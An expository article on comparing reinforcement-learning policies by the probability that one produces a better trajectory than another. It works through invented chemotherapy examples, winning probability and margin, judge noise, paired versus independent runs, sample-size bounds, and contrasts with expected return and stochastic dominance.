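# Comparing policies by the probability that one beats another

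## Policies, trajectories and preferences between trajectories

A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible next actions, based on everything that has happened so far. A dosing plan that a doctor adjusts to each month's test results is a policy, and so is a program that steers a robot. Because chance affects what follows an action, the same policy can turn out well on one occasion and badly on the next. Comparing two policies therefore requires comparing two distributions of possible outcomes.

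The usual way to compare policies is to give every possible trajectory, or course of events, a numerical score and choose the policy with the higher average. Another method needs only judgements about which of two trajectories is better. Under this method, one policy is better than another if, when each is run once, the first is more likely to produce the better trajectory than the worse one. This relation is called probabilistic dominance or statistical preference. It suits cases where people can rank outcomes but cannot put numbers on them. But it can be circular, with policy A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

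### From a policy to a distribution over trajectories

The standard model for such situations is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a numerical reward for each step, and a horizon, which is the number of decisions. The version used here has no rewards, a finite horizon n, and a distribution μ over starting states.

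A trajectory is the full record of one run:

h = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, aₙ, sₙ)

In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues call a trajectory a history. They give all trajectories the same length by repeating the final state whenever a run ends early.

The probability of a trajectory follows from the chain rule, by which a sequence has the probability of its first item times the probability of each later item given all that came before. The first item is the starting state, with probability μ(s₀). Each action has the probability π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) that the policy π gives it after the history hₜ₋₁ up to that point. Each new state has probability p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ), since in a Markov process only the last state and action matter. Hence

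P(h | π) = μ(s₀) × π(a₁ | h₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₁) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ₋₁) × p(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ)

The Markov assumption is convenient here but not necessary. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023), the next observation can depend on the entire history, and the product keeps the same form.

This invented example has two monthly decisions. A tumour is small or large, and the dose of a drug is low or high. The tumour starts large with probability 0.3 and small with probability 0.7, and then changes as follows.

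| Tumour now | Dose | Small next month | Large next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | low | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| small | high | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| large | low | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| large | high | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a policy gives a large tumour the high dose with probability 0.8 and a small tumour the low dose with probability 0.9. The trajectory (large, high, small, low, small) then has probability 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.0648. There are 32 trajectories, and their probabilities add up to 1.

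### Deterministic and randomised policies

A deterministic policy fixes one action after every history, so each action factor in the product is 0 or 1. If the policy in the example always treats a large tumour with the high dose and a small one with the low dose, the same trajectory has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09, and only eight of the 32 trajectories can occur. Four of these eight end with a small tumour, and their probabilities add up to 0.252 + 0.140 + 0.090 + 0.075 = 0.557.

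*From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (Weng, 2017) distinguishes two ways to randomise a policy. The policy can draw a random action at each step, or one policy can be drawn from a set at the start and followed for the whole run. The two are easy to confuse because "half high, half low" describes both. If a doctor tosses a coin every month to choose the dose, the trajectory (large, high, small, low, small) has probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.0225. If the doctor tosses one coin at the start to choose between "always high" and "always low", that trajectory has probability zero, since neither policy changes the dose. The trajectory (large, high, small, high, small) has probability 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.0675 with the single coin, twice its probability of 0.03375 with a monthly coin.

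The trajectory distribution of a single draw is simply the weighted average of the distributions of the policies in the set. Whether such a draw adds anything new depends on what the policies can remember. A policy with access to the full history can imitate the single coin: toss it in the first month, then repeat the same dose. The trick works in general. Let A₁(h) and A₂(h) be the products of the action probabilities of two policies along a history h, and let w₁ and w₂ be the chances of drawing each policy. After history h, choose action a with probability

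[w₁A₁(h, a) + w₂A₂(h, a)] / [w₁A₁(h) + w₂A₂(h)]

Multiplying these fractions along a trajectory cancels each numerator against the next denominator, leaving w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ for the whole trajectory, as with the single draw. A policy based only on the current tumour size cannot use these fractions, because the size does not reveal last month's dose. For such policies, a draw at the start produces distributions that no step-by-step randomisation can match.

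Each of these policies, however it randomises, induces a probability distribution over trajectories, and nothing else about the policy affects how a run turns out. Two policies that differ only after histories that never occur have the same distribution, so no one who cares about what happens in a run has a reason to choose between them. Colaço Carr and colleagues accordingly evaluate policies by the distributions they induce. Busa-Fekete and colleagues treat a policy in a given process as a random variable whose values are trajectories, so running the policy once draws one value. The distribution depends on both the policy and the environment, so a comparison between two policies holds only for the environment in which it was made.

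### Preferences between trajectories

Chess annotators have long judged positions without numbers, using symbols that mean, for example, "white is better" or "white has the upper hand". Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) point out in *Preference-based reinforcement learning* that the second is clearly preferable for white, but neither symbol gives a percentage of games won. Such a symbol also tends to apply to the whole sequence of moves that led to the position, so it serves as a judgment of a trajectory.

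A trajectory preference formalises this kind of judgement as a relation ⪰, where h ⪰ h′ means "h is at least as good as h′". If only h ⪰ h′ holds, h is strictly better, and if only h′ ⪰ h holds, h′ is strictly better. If both hold, the two are tied, and if neither holds, they are incomparable. The relation should be reflexive (every trajectory is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if h ⪰ h′ and h′ ⪰ h″, then h ⪰ h″). Such a relation is a preorder, and it is a total preorder if no pair is incomparable. Fürnkranz and colleagues speak more loosely of total and partial orders, as is common in this literature. Numerical scores always produce a total order, because any two numbers can be compared.

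Ties and incomparability can look alike, because in both cases neither trajectory is better. One way to distinguish them is to improve one trajectory slightly. Suppose h⁺ is slightly better than h. If h and h′ are tied, then by transitivity h⁺ is also better than h′. If h and h′ are incomparable, h⁺ and h′ may well be incomparable too. Incomparability arises naturally when several things matter and nobody has specified how to trade them off against each other.

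### The treatment example

The standard illustration is a simulated course of chemotherapy, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2009 and which several later papers reuse. The simulation runs for six months. Each month the policy sees the tumour size Y and the toxicity X, a measure of how unwell the drug has made the patient, and sets a dose D between 0 and 1. With the parameter values that Fürnkranz and colleagues use, the monthly changes are

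change in Y = 0.15 × max(X, X₀) − 1.2 × (D − 0.5), as long as a tumour remains

change in X = 0.10 × max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

where X₀ and Y₀ are the starting values. A patient who starts with tumour size 1.5 and toxicity 0.5 and receives the full dose has a tumour of 0.975 and a toxicity of 1.25 after one month. With a dose of 0.1 the figures are 2.055 and 0.17. Death strikes at random, at a rate of exp(−4 + X + Y). Since X and Y add up to 2.225 after either dose, the first dose settles which burden the patient carries but not, at that point, how great the danger of death is. Given the doses, all the chance in a trajectory comes from the patient's starting condition and from death.

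Zhao and colleagues scored these trajectories with rewards. In the version that Busa-Fekete and colleagues print, a month adds 5 points if toxicity rises by less than one half and subtracts 5 if it rises by more. Tumour size is scored the same way. A month that begins without a tumour adds another 15, and a month in which the patient dies scores −60. Fürnkranz and colleagues call the −60 "a rather arbitrary number". They add that the scheme needs four thresholds and eight scores, and that its designers noticed how strongly these values affected the results.

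A short calculation supports the complaint. Suppose a patient's tumour vanishes in the first month, toxicity never rises by more than one half in a month, and the patient dies in the sixth. The total is 10 + 4 × 25 − 60 = 50. Another patient takes the full dose throughout and survives, but toxicity rises by more than one half every month and the tumour is kept in check without ever disappearing. This patient's total is 0, so the scores rank the patient who died above the one who survived. If death scored −120 instead of −60, the first total would be −10 and the order would reverse. There is no medical basis for choosing one figure over the other. Weng makes the broader point that it may be impossible to give a single number for the treatment of a life-threatening illness.

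In the alternative ordering, a trajectory in which the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies, and two trajectories that both end in death are incomparable. If the patient survives in both, h ⪰ h′ when h is no worse than h′ on both the highest toxicity during the six months and the tumour size at the end (Pareto dominance). Four invented trajectories illustrate this ordering.

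| Trajectory | Outcome | Highest toxicity | Final tumour size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | survives | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| B | survives | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| C | survives | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| D | dies | not compared | not compared |

A is better than B on both toxicity and final tumour size. C is incomparable with A and B because it has lower toxicity but a larger final tumour than either. This is not a tie, because C would still be incomparable with both if its final tumour shrank from 1.6 to 1.5. All three are better than D.

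The ordering avoids the exchange rates but still involves debatable choices. It uses the worst month of toxicity rather than the average, and it treats a death in the first month as incomparable with a death in the sixth, which few patients would accept. It also leaves many pairs undecided. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that if a share p of patients die, at least p² of the pairs are incomparable, so a death rate of 80 per cent leaves at least 64 per cent of all pairs incomparable.

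### From trajectories to policies

An order on trajectories does not by itself order policies, because it compares single runs, and a policy can produce many different ones. Suppose 70 per cent of patients survive under one policy and 60 per cent under another, and draw one patient from each independently. Only the first policy's patient survives with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and only the second's with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Both survive with probability 0.42, in which case toxicity and tumour size may decide which run is better. Both die with probability 0.12. The trajectory order ranks many of these pairs, some in favour of each policy, but it gives no rule for combining the results and no scores to average. The order alone settles which policy is better only when every possible trajectory of one is better than every possible trajectory of the other. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues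 (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, wrote the treatment ordering as a comparison of policies, one of them better "if the patient survives" under it and not under the other, although survival is a property of a single run. The 2012 article by Fürnkranz and colleagues, which extends that paper, states the ordering for trajectories.

The question arose in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, normally from numerical rewards. According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, two groups independently introduced a preference-based version at the same time. One group, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, published *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), with experiments on a robot in a maze and on two interacting robots. They explain in *APRIL* (2012) that their motive was swarm robotics, where the goal concerns the behaviour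 of the whole swarm, so nobody knows what reward an individual robot should get. The human expert can neither write down a reward nor demonstrate the right behaviour, but can still watch a robot and say whether its latest attempt was better than the best one before. The method uses these rankings to fit a utility function on trajectories, and it scores a policy by the average utility of its trajectories. Policies therefore still get numerical scores, which rank them completely.

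Cheng and colleagues used only comparisons. They defined one action as better than another in a given state if, when the same policy is followed afterwards, the trajectory that starts with the first action is more likely to be preferred to the trajectory that starts with the second than the other way round. They considered a fuller discussion beyond the scope of their paper. A year later, Fürnkranz and colleagues stated the general problem as the need for a preference relation on probability distributions over trajectories. For this they used a version of stochastic dominance, a stricter test that leaves many policies unranked. Busa-Fekete and colleagues, who speak of "lifting" the preference from trajectories to policies, returned to comparing probabilities and applied the comparison to whole policies.

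## The probability that one policy beats another

Suppose two policies, π and π′, each run once, independently, in the same environment. The pair of trajectories (h, h′) then has probability P(h | π) × P(h′ | π′). The probability that π has the better run is the sum of these products over all pairs in which h is better than h′. Busa-Fekete and colleagues compare this probability with the probability that π′ has the better run.

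### Winning probability and margin

Give each pair of trajectories a score s(h, h′), equal to 1 if h is strictly better, 0 if h′ is strictly better, and 1/2 if neither is. The winning probability of π against π′ is the average of this score:

S(π, π′) = Σₕ Σₕ′ P(h | π) × P(h′ | π′) × s(h, h′)

The margin φ is the same double sum with a different score k(h, h′), equal to 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise:

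φ(π, π′) = Σₕ Σₕ′ P(h | π) × P(h′ | π′) × k(h, h′)

Let W be the probability that π has the better run, L the probability that π′ has it, and N the probability that neither run is better. Then S = W + N/2 and φ = W − L. Because W + L + N = 1, φ = 2S − 1. The policy π beats π′ when S(π, π′) > 1/2, or equivalently, when the margin φ is positive, which means W > L.

The literature states the definition in several forms. *Multivariate winning probabilities* (Montes, Montes and De Baets, 2018) applies statistical preference to random variables with numerical values. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses the margin. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) writes φ for S − 1/2, which is half the margin. Buffet and colleagues compare the probability that h is at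 least as good as h′ with the probability that h′ is at least as good as h. This adds the probability of a tie to both sides, which doesn't change the result of the comparison.

Usage also varies for evenly matched policies. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, say that a policy wins against another when S is at least 1/2, and *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) uses "beats" in the same sense. Under that definition, evenly matched policies beat each other, and every policy beats itself. Here, "beats" always requires S to be greater than 1/2.

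### A worked comparison

The four treatment trajectories from the previous section are enough for a complete calculation. A is better than B, C is incomparable with both, and all three are better than D. Here D stands for any run in which the patient dies.

Suppose π produces B with probability 0.5, C with probability 0.2 and D with probability 0.3, while π′ produces A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.1 and D with probability 0.4. Each cell of the table gives the probability of a pair and the result for π.

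| | π′ produces A (0.5) | π′ produces B (0.1) | π′ produces D (0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π produces B (0.5) | 0.25, loss | 0.05, tie | 0.20, win |
| π produces C (0.2) | 0.10, incomparable | 0.02, incomparable | 0.08, win |
| π produces D (0.3) | 0.15, loss | 0.03, loss | 0.12, incomparable |

The wins add up to W = 0.28, the losses to L = 0.43 and the undecided pairs to N = 0.29. So S(π, π′) = 0.28 + 0.145 = 0.425 and φ(π, π′) = −0.15.

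So π′ beats π, although only 60 per cent of its patients survive, against 70 per cent under π. On survival alone π is ahead, since the probability that only its patient survives is 0.28, against 0.18 for π′. But π′ often produces A where π produces B, and these pairs add 0.25 to π's losses. A loss counts the same whether the patient died or only had a somewhat larger tumour and worse toxicity. The trajectory order places A above B and B above D, but does not specify which gap is wider.

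### Any two policies are comparable

For any two trajectories, s(h, h′) + s(h′, h) = 1. If one of them is better, the two scores are 1 and 0, and otherwise both are 1/2. The pair also has the same probability, P(h | π) × P(h′ | π′), whichever policy comes first. Adding the two double sums term by term therefore gives

S(π, π′) + S(π′, π) = Σₕ Σₕ′ P(h | π) × P(h′ | π′) × 1 = 1

Montes and colleagues call this property reciprocity. In the example, S(π′, π) must be 0.575. Reciprocity also means that the margin satisfies φ(π, π′) = −φ(π′, π), so every policy has a margin of zero against itself.

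It follows that either one policy beats the other or both have probability exactly 1/2. Any two policies are therefore comparable, even if many of their trajectories are not. However, this may not rank all policies, because the relation can contain cycles.

### The margin is linear in each distribution

Suppose a single random draw at the start selects π₁ with probability λ and π₂ with probability 1 − λ. Putting the weighted average of their trajectory distributions into the double sum and separating the two parts gives

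φ(λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂, π′) = λφ(π₁, π′) + (1 − λ)φ(π₂, π′)

The same holds for mixtures in the second position, and for S. For example, π has a margin of −0.15 against π′. A policy that always produces C wins when π′ produces D and is otherwise incomparable, so its margin is 0.4. An even mixture of π and this policy has a margin of 0.5 × (−0.15) + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.125, so it beats π′.

*Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) calls functions with these two properties skew-symmetric (swapping the arguments changes the sign) and bilinear (the function is linear in each argument). It credits Fishburn (1982) with using them as utility functions. Ordinary expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q).

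The margin is linear in a policy's distribution over trajectories, but not in its action probabilities at each step. For example, a policy that independently chooses the high dose with probability x in each of two months, with no other source of chance, gives equal doses with probability x² + (1 − x)². If the opponent always produces a trajectory that is worse than any run with equal doses and better than any run with unequal doses, the margin is (1 − 2x)². This is 1 if the policy always chooses the high dose or always the low dose, but 0 if it tosses a fair coin each month. If it tosses the coin once at the start and uses the result for both months, the margin is still 1.

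Swamy and colleagues replace a random choice among policies with a single policy that has the averaged trajectory distribution. But their policies choose actions using only the current state, which, as the previous section showed, is not always enough to match the average.

Linearity also has a practical use. Against a fixed opponent, trajectories have numerical scores after all. The score of h is its margin against one run of the opponent,

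r(h) = Σₕ′ P(h′ | π′) × k(h, h′)

and the margin of any policy against π′ is the average of r(h) over its trajectories. Against π′, the scores are 0.5 for A, −0.1 for B, 0.4 for C and −0.6 for D. Averaging them over the trajectories of π gives 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.6) = −0.15, as before. Methods that maximise an average score can therefore search for the policy that does best against π′. Swamy and colleagues base their training method on this: each trajectory earns a reward equal to the proportion of other sampled trajectories that it beats.

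These scores change with the opponent, however. Against π, they are 0.8 for trajectory A, 0.3 for both B and C, and −0.7 for D, whereas against π′, C scores 0.5 higher than B. With expected return, the gap between two trajectories would be the same against every opponent.

### What counting undecided pairs as one half hides

Following Hemelrijk (1952), Busa-Fekete and colleagues count an incomparable pair as half a win for each side. Otherwise, S(π, π′) and S(π′, π) would add up to less than 1 whenever some pairs are incomparable. This doesn't change which policy wins, since both sides gain N/2, but it gives very different situations the same winning probability.

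| First policy | Second policy | Wins | Losses | Tied | Incomparable | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always A | always A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| always A | always C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| always B | A or D, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Nobody has a reason to prefer one of two policies if both always produce A. The choice between "always A" and "always C" may matter a great deal to a patient, but the answer depends on how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth, which the order does not specify. The choice between a certain B and an even chance of A or death is a question about risk.

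A winning probability of 1/2 does not mean that two policies are equally good. "Always A" beats "always B" with certainty, yet "always C" has a winning probability of exactly 1/2 against each. If 1/2 meant "equally good", "always A" and "always B" would both be as good as "always C", and therefore as good as each other.

Undecided pairs can also make a clear advantage look negligible. Suppose 80 per cent of patients die under each of two policies. Both patients die in 64 per cent of pairs, which leaves those pairs undecided. Only the patient under the first policy survives in 16 per cent, only the patient under the second survives in 16 per cent, and both survive in 4 per cent. Even if every survivor under the first policy is better off than every survivor under the second, the first policy's winning probability is only 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.32 = 0.52, where 0.32 is half the share of undecided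 pairs.

One alternative is to leave out the undecided pairs and report W / (W + L). The winner stays the same, and the figure in this example rises to 0.20 / 0.36, or about 0.56. But this ratio can make a small advantage look large. If π wins 2 per cent of all pairs, loses 1 per cent and is otherwise incomparable with its opponent, the ratio is 0.67 while S is 0.505. Unlike S, the ratio is not linear in the distributions, and it is undefined if every pair is undecided. Reporting the wins, losses, ties and incomparable pairs separately, next to S, is more informative.

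### Judges who answer with a probability

So far each pair of trajectories has had a fixed verdict. In practice a person may answer differently on different days, and different people may disagree. Let C(h, h′) be the probability that the judge chooses h over h′. The winning probability becomes

S(π, π′) = Σₕ Σₕ′ P(h | π) × P(h′ | π′) × C(h, h′)

The fixed verdicts are the special case in which C is always 0, 1/2 or 1. Munos and colleagues use the general form for language models, where a policy produces responses to a prompt. They suggest reading C as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other.

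Reciprocity and linearity of the margin still hold if C(h, h′) + C(h′, h) = 1. The condition fails when a judge favours whichever trajectory comes first. If a judge picks the first of two equally good trajectories 60 per cent of the time, the sum is 1.2. Presenting each pair in random order fixes this, because C(h, h′) is then the average over both orders.

With such a judge, S combines randomness in the trajectories with disagreement among people. A winning probability of 0.7 may mean that everyone agrees about every pair and π has the better run 70 per cent of the time. It may also mean that each policy always produces the same trajectory and 70 per cent of people prefer the one from π. In the second case, running π again would not satisfy the other 30 per cent.

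Errors by the judge can change which policy wins. If the judge gets every decided pair wrong with the same probability e, the margin is multiplied by 1 − 2e. An error rate of 20 per cent would turn the margin of −0.15 in the worked comparison into −0.09, and π′ would still win. But error rates are unlikely to be the same for all pairs, because survival is easier to judge than the difference between A and B. Suppose the judge always recognises survival but guesses between A and B. The 0.25 of losses from those pairs then splits evenly into wins and losses, so π wins with a margin of 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10. If the judge still always recognises survival, π wins whenever the judge is wrong about A and B more than 30 per cent of the time.

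A judge can also hesitate more when the difference is smaller. Xu and colleagues compare a policy that earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise with a policy that always earns 0.01. If the judge always picks the higher reward, the first policy's winning probability is only 0.1. Suppose instead that the judge picks a trajectory with reward r over one with reward r′ with probability 1/2 + (r − r′)/2. The judge then almost always chooses a reward of 1 over 0.01, but hardly distinguishes 0.01 from 0. The first policy's winning probability becomes 0.1 × 0.995 + 0.9 × 0.495 = 0.545, so it beats the second. Many papers, including *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), assume a logistic judge, whose choice probability follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between two hidden scores.

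### Paired and independent draws

Multiplying P(h | π) by P(h′ | π′) assumes that the two runs are independent. Testing both policies on the same case instead can give a different probability that one beats the other.

Suppose mild and severe cases are equally common, and higher outcomes are better. Policy π achieves 10 in a mild case and 1 in a severe one, while π′ achieves 9 and 0. If both policies face the same case, π always wins, by 10 to 9 or by 1 to 0. If each policy faces its own randomly chosen case, there are four equally likely pairs: 10 against 9, 10 against 0, 1 against 9, and 1 against 0. Policy π loses only the third, so it wins with probability 75 per cent.

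The winner can depend on whether the policies are compared on the same case or on independent cases. Suppose there are three equally common types of case, on which π achieves 2, 3 and 0 and π′ achieves 1, 2 and 3, respectively. On the same case, π wins two times out of three. With independent cases there are nine equally likely pairs, of which π wins three, loses four and ties two. Counting each tie as half a win, π has a winning probability of 4/9, so π′ beats it.

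The contrast between paired and independent draws is sharpest when two policies have the same distribution. Let X be equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n, and let Y be the next rank up, with 1 following n. Y has the same distribution as X but is higher unless X equals n, so Y wins with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 99 per cent for 100 ranks. If the draws are independent, each wins with probability 1/2, counting a tie as half a win. Repeating the shift gives a series of policies that each beat the one before with probability (n − 1)/n, and the nth shift returns to X, so this kind of pairing can itself produce cycles.

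Statistical preference uses the joint distribution, which Montes and colleagues regard as an advantage because it can account for dependence between the alternatives. This has a drawback for comparing policies, because with fully paired draws one policy can beat another almost every time even though both have the same trajectory distribution.

A compromise is to share only the starting state. Munos and colleagues draw a prompt, let both policies respond to it independently, and average over prompts:

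S(π, π′) = Σₓ μ(x) × Σₕ Σₕ′ P(h | π, x) × P(h′ | π′, x) × C(h, h′)

Here μ(x) is the probability of prompt x. This version still depends only on what each policy does from each starting state, and it is still reciprocal and linear. It is the natural choice for language models, since there is little point in comparing answers to different questions. If the starting state is always the same, this version is the same as the independent one.

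Simulators allow closer pairing, because they can run every policy on the same starting states and the same sequences of random numbers. Buffet and colleagues describe this technique, which was introduced in the PEGASUS framework. It greatly reduces the sampling error in comparisons of average reward. It cannot distort those comparisons, because the difference between two averages does not depend on how the runs are paired. But the probability that one policy beats another does depend on the pairing, so the technique changes the quantity being estimated.

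Whether to use paired or independent runs depends on the question. Paired runs are needed to find how often a given patient would do better under π than under π′, but outside a simulator each patient receives only one course of treatment, so nobody observes both runs. Suppose patients treated under π have outcomes of 10 and 1 in equal numbers, and a separate group treated under π′ has outcomes of 9 and 0 in equal numbers. If the patients who reach 10 under π would reach 9 under π′, π is better for everyone. If they would reach 0 under π′, π is better for only half. The data are consistent with any proportion from 50 to 100 per cent, although the probability that π wins with independent runs is 75 per cent in every case.

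### Estimating the winning probability

The trajectory distributions are rarely known in full, but it is often possible to run each policy n times and compare the recorded runs, or rollouts. If h₁, …, hₙ are the rollouts of π and h′₁, …, h′ₙ those of π′, the estimate is the average score over all n² pairs:

Ŝ = (1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(hᵢ, h′ⱼ)

Statisticians call this the Mann–Whitney statistic. Suppose three rollouts of π give B, C and D, and three rollouts of π′ give A, A and D. B scores 0, 0 and 1, C scores 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and D scores 0, 0 and 1/2. The total is 3.5, so Ŝ = 3.5/9, or about 0.39. If all the rollouts are independent, each of the n² scores has expected value S(π, π′), so their average does too.

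A hundred rollouts per policy yield 10,000 comparisons, but these are far less informative than 10,000 independent ones. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that, with n rollouts per policy, all the comparisons are combinations of only 2n independent draws. If one rollout of π ends in death, that bad result affects all n comparisons that include it. When both policies have the same continuous distribution of numerical outcomes, ties do not occur and the standard error of Ŝ is √((2n + 1)/(12n²)), or 0.041 for n = 100. Ten thousand independent comparisons would have a standard error of 0.005. Using each rollout only once, in 100 separate pairs, would give 0.050, so the other 9,900 comparisons reduce the standard error only from 0.050 to 0.041.

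Busa-Fekete and colleagues use a bound on the error that Hoeffding proved in 1963. For any ε > 0,

P(|Ŝ − S| ≥ ε) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²)

The bound contains n rather than n² for the same reason. With n rollouts from each policy, the comparisons can be arranged in n rounds so that each rollout appears once per round and each pair is compared exactly once. The n comparisons within a round are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality for independent observations gives the bound for that round's average. Ŝ is the average of all the rounds. The rounds depend on one another, but averaging them cannot weaken the bound because the proof uses a convex function of the error.

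To keep the error below 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, 2exp(−2n × 0.05²) must be at most 0.05. This requires n ≥ ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 737.8, or 738 rollouts of each policy. Comparing every rollout of one policy with every rollout of the other would take 544,644 judgements, which is manageable for a computer but far too many for a human judge. A human judge can instead make 738 comparisons, using each rollout once, which satisfies the same bound.

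The bound is cautious because it holds for all trajectory distributions. For two identical continuous distributions, a normal approximation suggests that about 257 rollouts per policy are enough for the same precision. Bounds based on the observed variance might reduce the number in other cases too, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that incomparable pairs make the variance harder to estimate, and they leave open whether such bounds apply.

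The estimator has to match how the runs are drawn. The average over all n² pairs estimates the independent winning probability. Estimating the paired version requires comparing only rollouts from the same case. In the example with mild and severe cases, comparing all pairs would give about 75 per cent however many rollouts were used, although π wins every paired comparison.

The closer S is to 1/2, the more rollouts it takes to find out which policy wins. In the worked comparison, S = 0.425, so an error smaller than 0.075 is enough to identify the winner. The bound guarantees this at 95 per cent confidence with 328 rollouts per policy. If S were 0.49, it would take 18,445. If S is exactly 1/2, no number of rollouts will identify a winner. Busa-Fekete and colleagues exclude this case when they analyse their racing algorithm, which keeps sampling policies until the comparisons are clear enough.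 They argue that S will almost never be exactly 1/2 in practice. This is plausible when most pairs of trajectories can be ranked, but S is exactly 1/2 for two policies whose trajectories are always incomparable.

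## How the relation differs from expected return and stochastic dominance

The winning probability depends only on which trajectory in each pair is better, if either is. Expected return, the usual measure of a policy, also depends on how much better it is. The two measures can therefore rank two policies differently even when every trajectory has a reliable score.

### Rescaling the rewards

Suppose each trajectory h has a return R(h), the sum of its rewards, and higher returns are better. Replacing R(h) with f(R(h)), where f is any strictly increasing function, such as the cube, does not change the order of the returns, so every score s(h, h′) stays the same. The trajectory probabilities do not depend on the rewards, so S(π, π′) and the winner also stay the same.

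Expected return can reverse its ranking of two policies when the sizes of the returns change but their order does not. Suppose one policy always earns 1, and another earns 100 with probability 0.49 and 0 otherwise. The first policy beats the second because it earns more with probability 0.51, although its average return is 1 and the second's is 49. If the 100 is replaced by 2, the second policy's average falls to 0.98, and expected return also favours the first. If it is replaced by a million, the second policy's average is 490,000. S is 0.51 in all three cases. Only changes of the form aR + b, with a positive a, are guaranteed to preserve the order of the averages.

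The function f has to apply to the return of the whole trajectory, not to each reward. A trajectory with rewards 2 and 2 has a lower return than one with rewards 0 and 5, but taking the square root of each reward reverses the order, giving totals of 2.83 and 2.24. Changing the penalty for death from −60 to −120 also reversed the order of two trajectories in the treatment simulation. S is arbitrary if the rewards that determine which trajectory is better are arbitrary.

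### Arbitrary and known magnitudes

Ignoring magnitudes is an advantage when any numbers assigned to the outcomes would be arbitrary. Montes and colleagues describe a company that must choose a product strategy for the coming year without knowing what the economy will do. Its experts cannot put numbers on the results, so they use seven grades: none, very low, low, medium, high, very high and perfect. One expert grades two of the strategies as follows.

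| Probability of scenario | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product for very high incomes | very low | none | medium | very high | perfect | high |
| Product for medium incomes | low | medium | medium | medium | medium | perfect |

Numbering the grades from 1 to 7 gives both products an average of exactly 4.8. If "perfect" counts as 8, the medium-income product leads by 5.1 to 5.0. If "very high" counts as 6.5 instead of 6, the other product leads by 4.9 to 4.8. The expert's grades give no reason to prefer one numbering over another. In the same scenario, the medium-income product does better with probability 0.5 and worse with probability 0.4, so its winning probability is 0.55 under every numbering. This figure depends on comparing the products in the same scenario, and would be 0.44 if their scenarios were drawn independently.

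Ignoring known magnitudes discards information. If the figures in the earlier example are lives saved, few people would choose to save one person for certain over a 49 per cent chance of saving a hundred. The relation also ignores the severity of rare disasters. Suppose a drug shortens a cold by an hour in 99 patients out of 100 and kills the hundredth. It beats no treatment with a winning probability of 0.99. This result is unacceptable even when outcomes can only be ranked, because a patient who cannot put a number on death may still be sure that it is far worse than an extra hour of a cold.

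Which policy wins can also depend on how many runs make up a trajectory. If each policy in the example runs twice and the rewards add up, the first earns 2, and the second earns at least 100 unless it fails both times. The second fails both times with probability 0.51², or about 0.26, so it now wins with probability of about 0.74. The average returns double, to 2 and 98.

In the working paper *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, Blavatskyy (2004) treats choosing the most probable winner as a heuristic that ignores some available information and applies only to some decisions, such as those between options with equal or similar expected values.

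The winning probability still gives outcomes numerical scores when the opponent is fixed. Against the policy that earns 100 with probability 0.49, the winning probability is 0.255 for an outcome of 0, 0.51 for 1 and 0.755 for 100. The step from 0 to 1 raises it by 0.255, slightly more than the 0.245 from 1 to 100. The size of a step depends on how often the opponent's outcomes fall in that range, not on how much the step matters to anyone.

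Montes and colleagues note that the relation is closer to a comparison of medians than of means. A policy whose outcome is certain beats any policy that is more likely to do worse than that outcome than better. But when both outcomes are uncertain, a policy can beat another that has a higher median. For example, a policy that earns 10 with probability 0.4 and 2 otherwise has a median of 2, while one that earns 3 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise has a median of 3. The first wins with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64.

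### Stochastic dominance

First-order stochastic dominance is a stricter test that also needs only the order of the outcomes. A policy π dominates π′ if, for every threshold t, π is at least as likely as π′ to achieve a return R above t. Montes and colleagues give the equivalent condition that the average of u(R) is at least as high under π as under π′ for every increasing function u. If π dominates π′, no increasing rescaling of the returns can give π′ a higher expected return.

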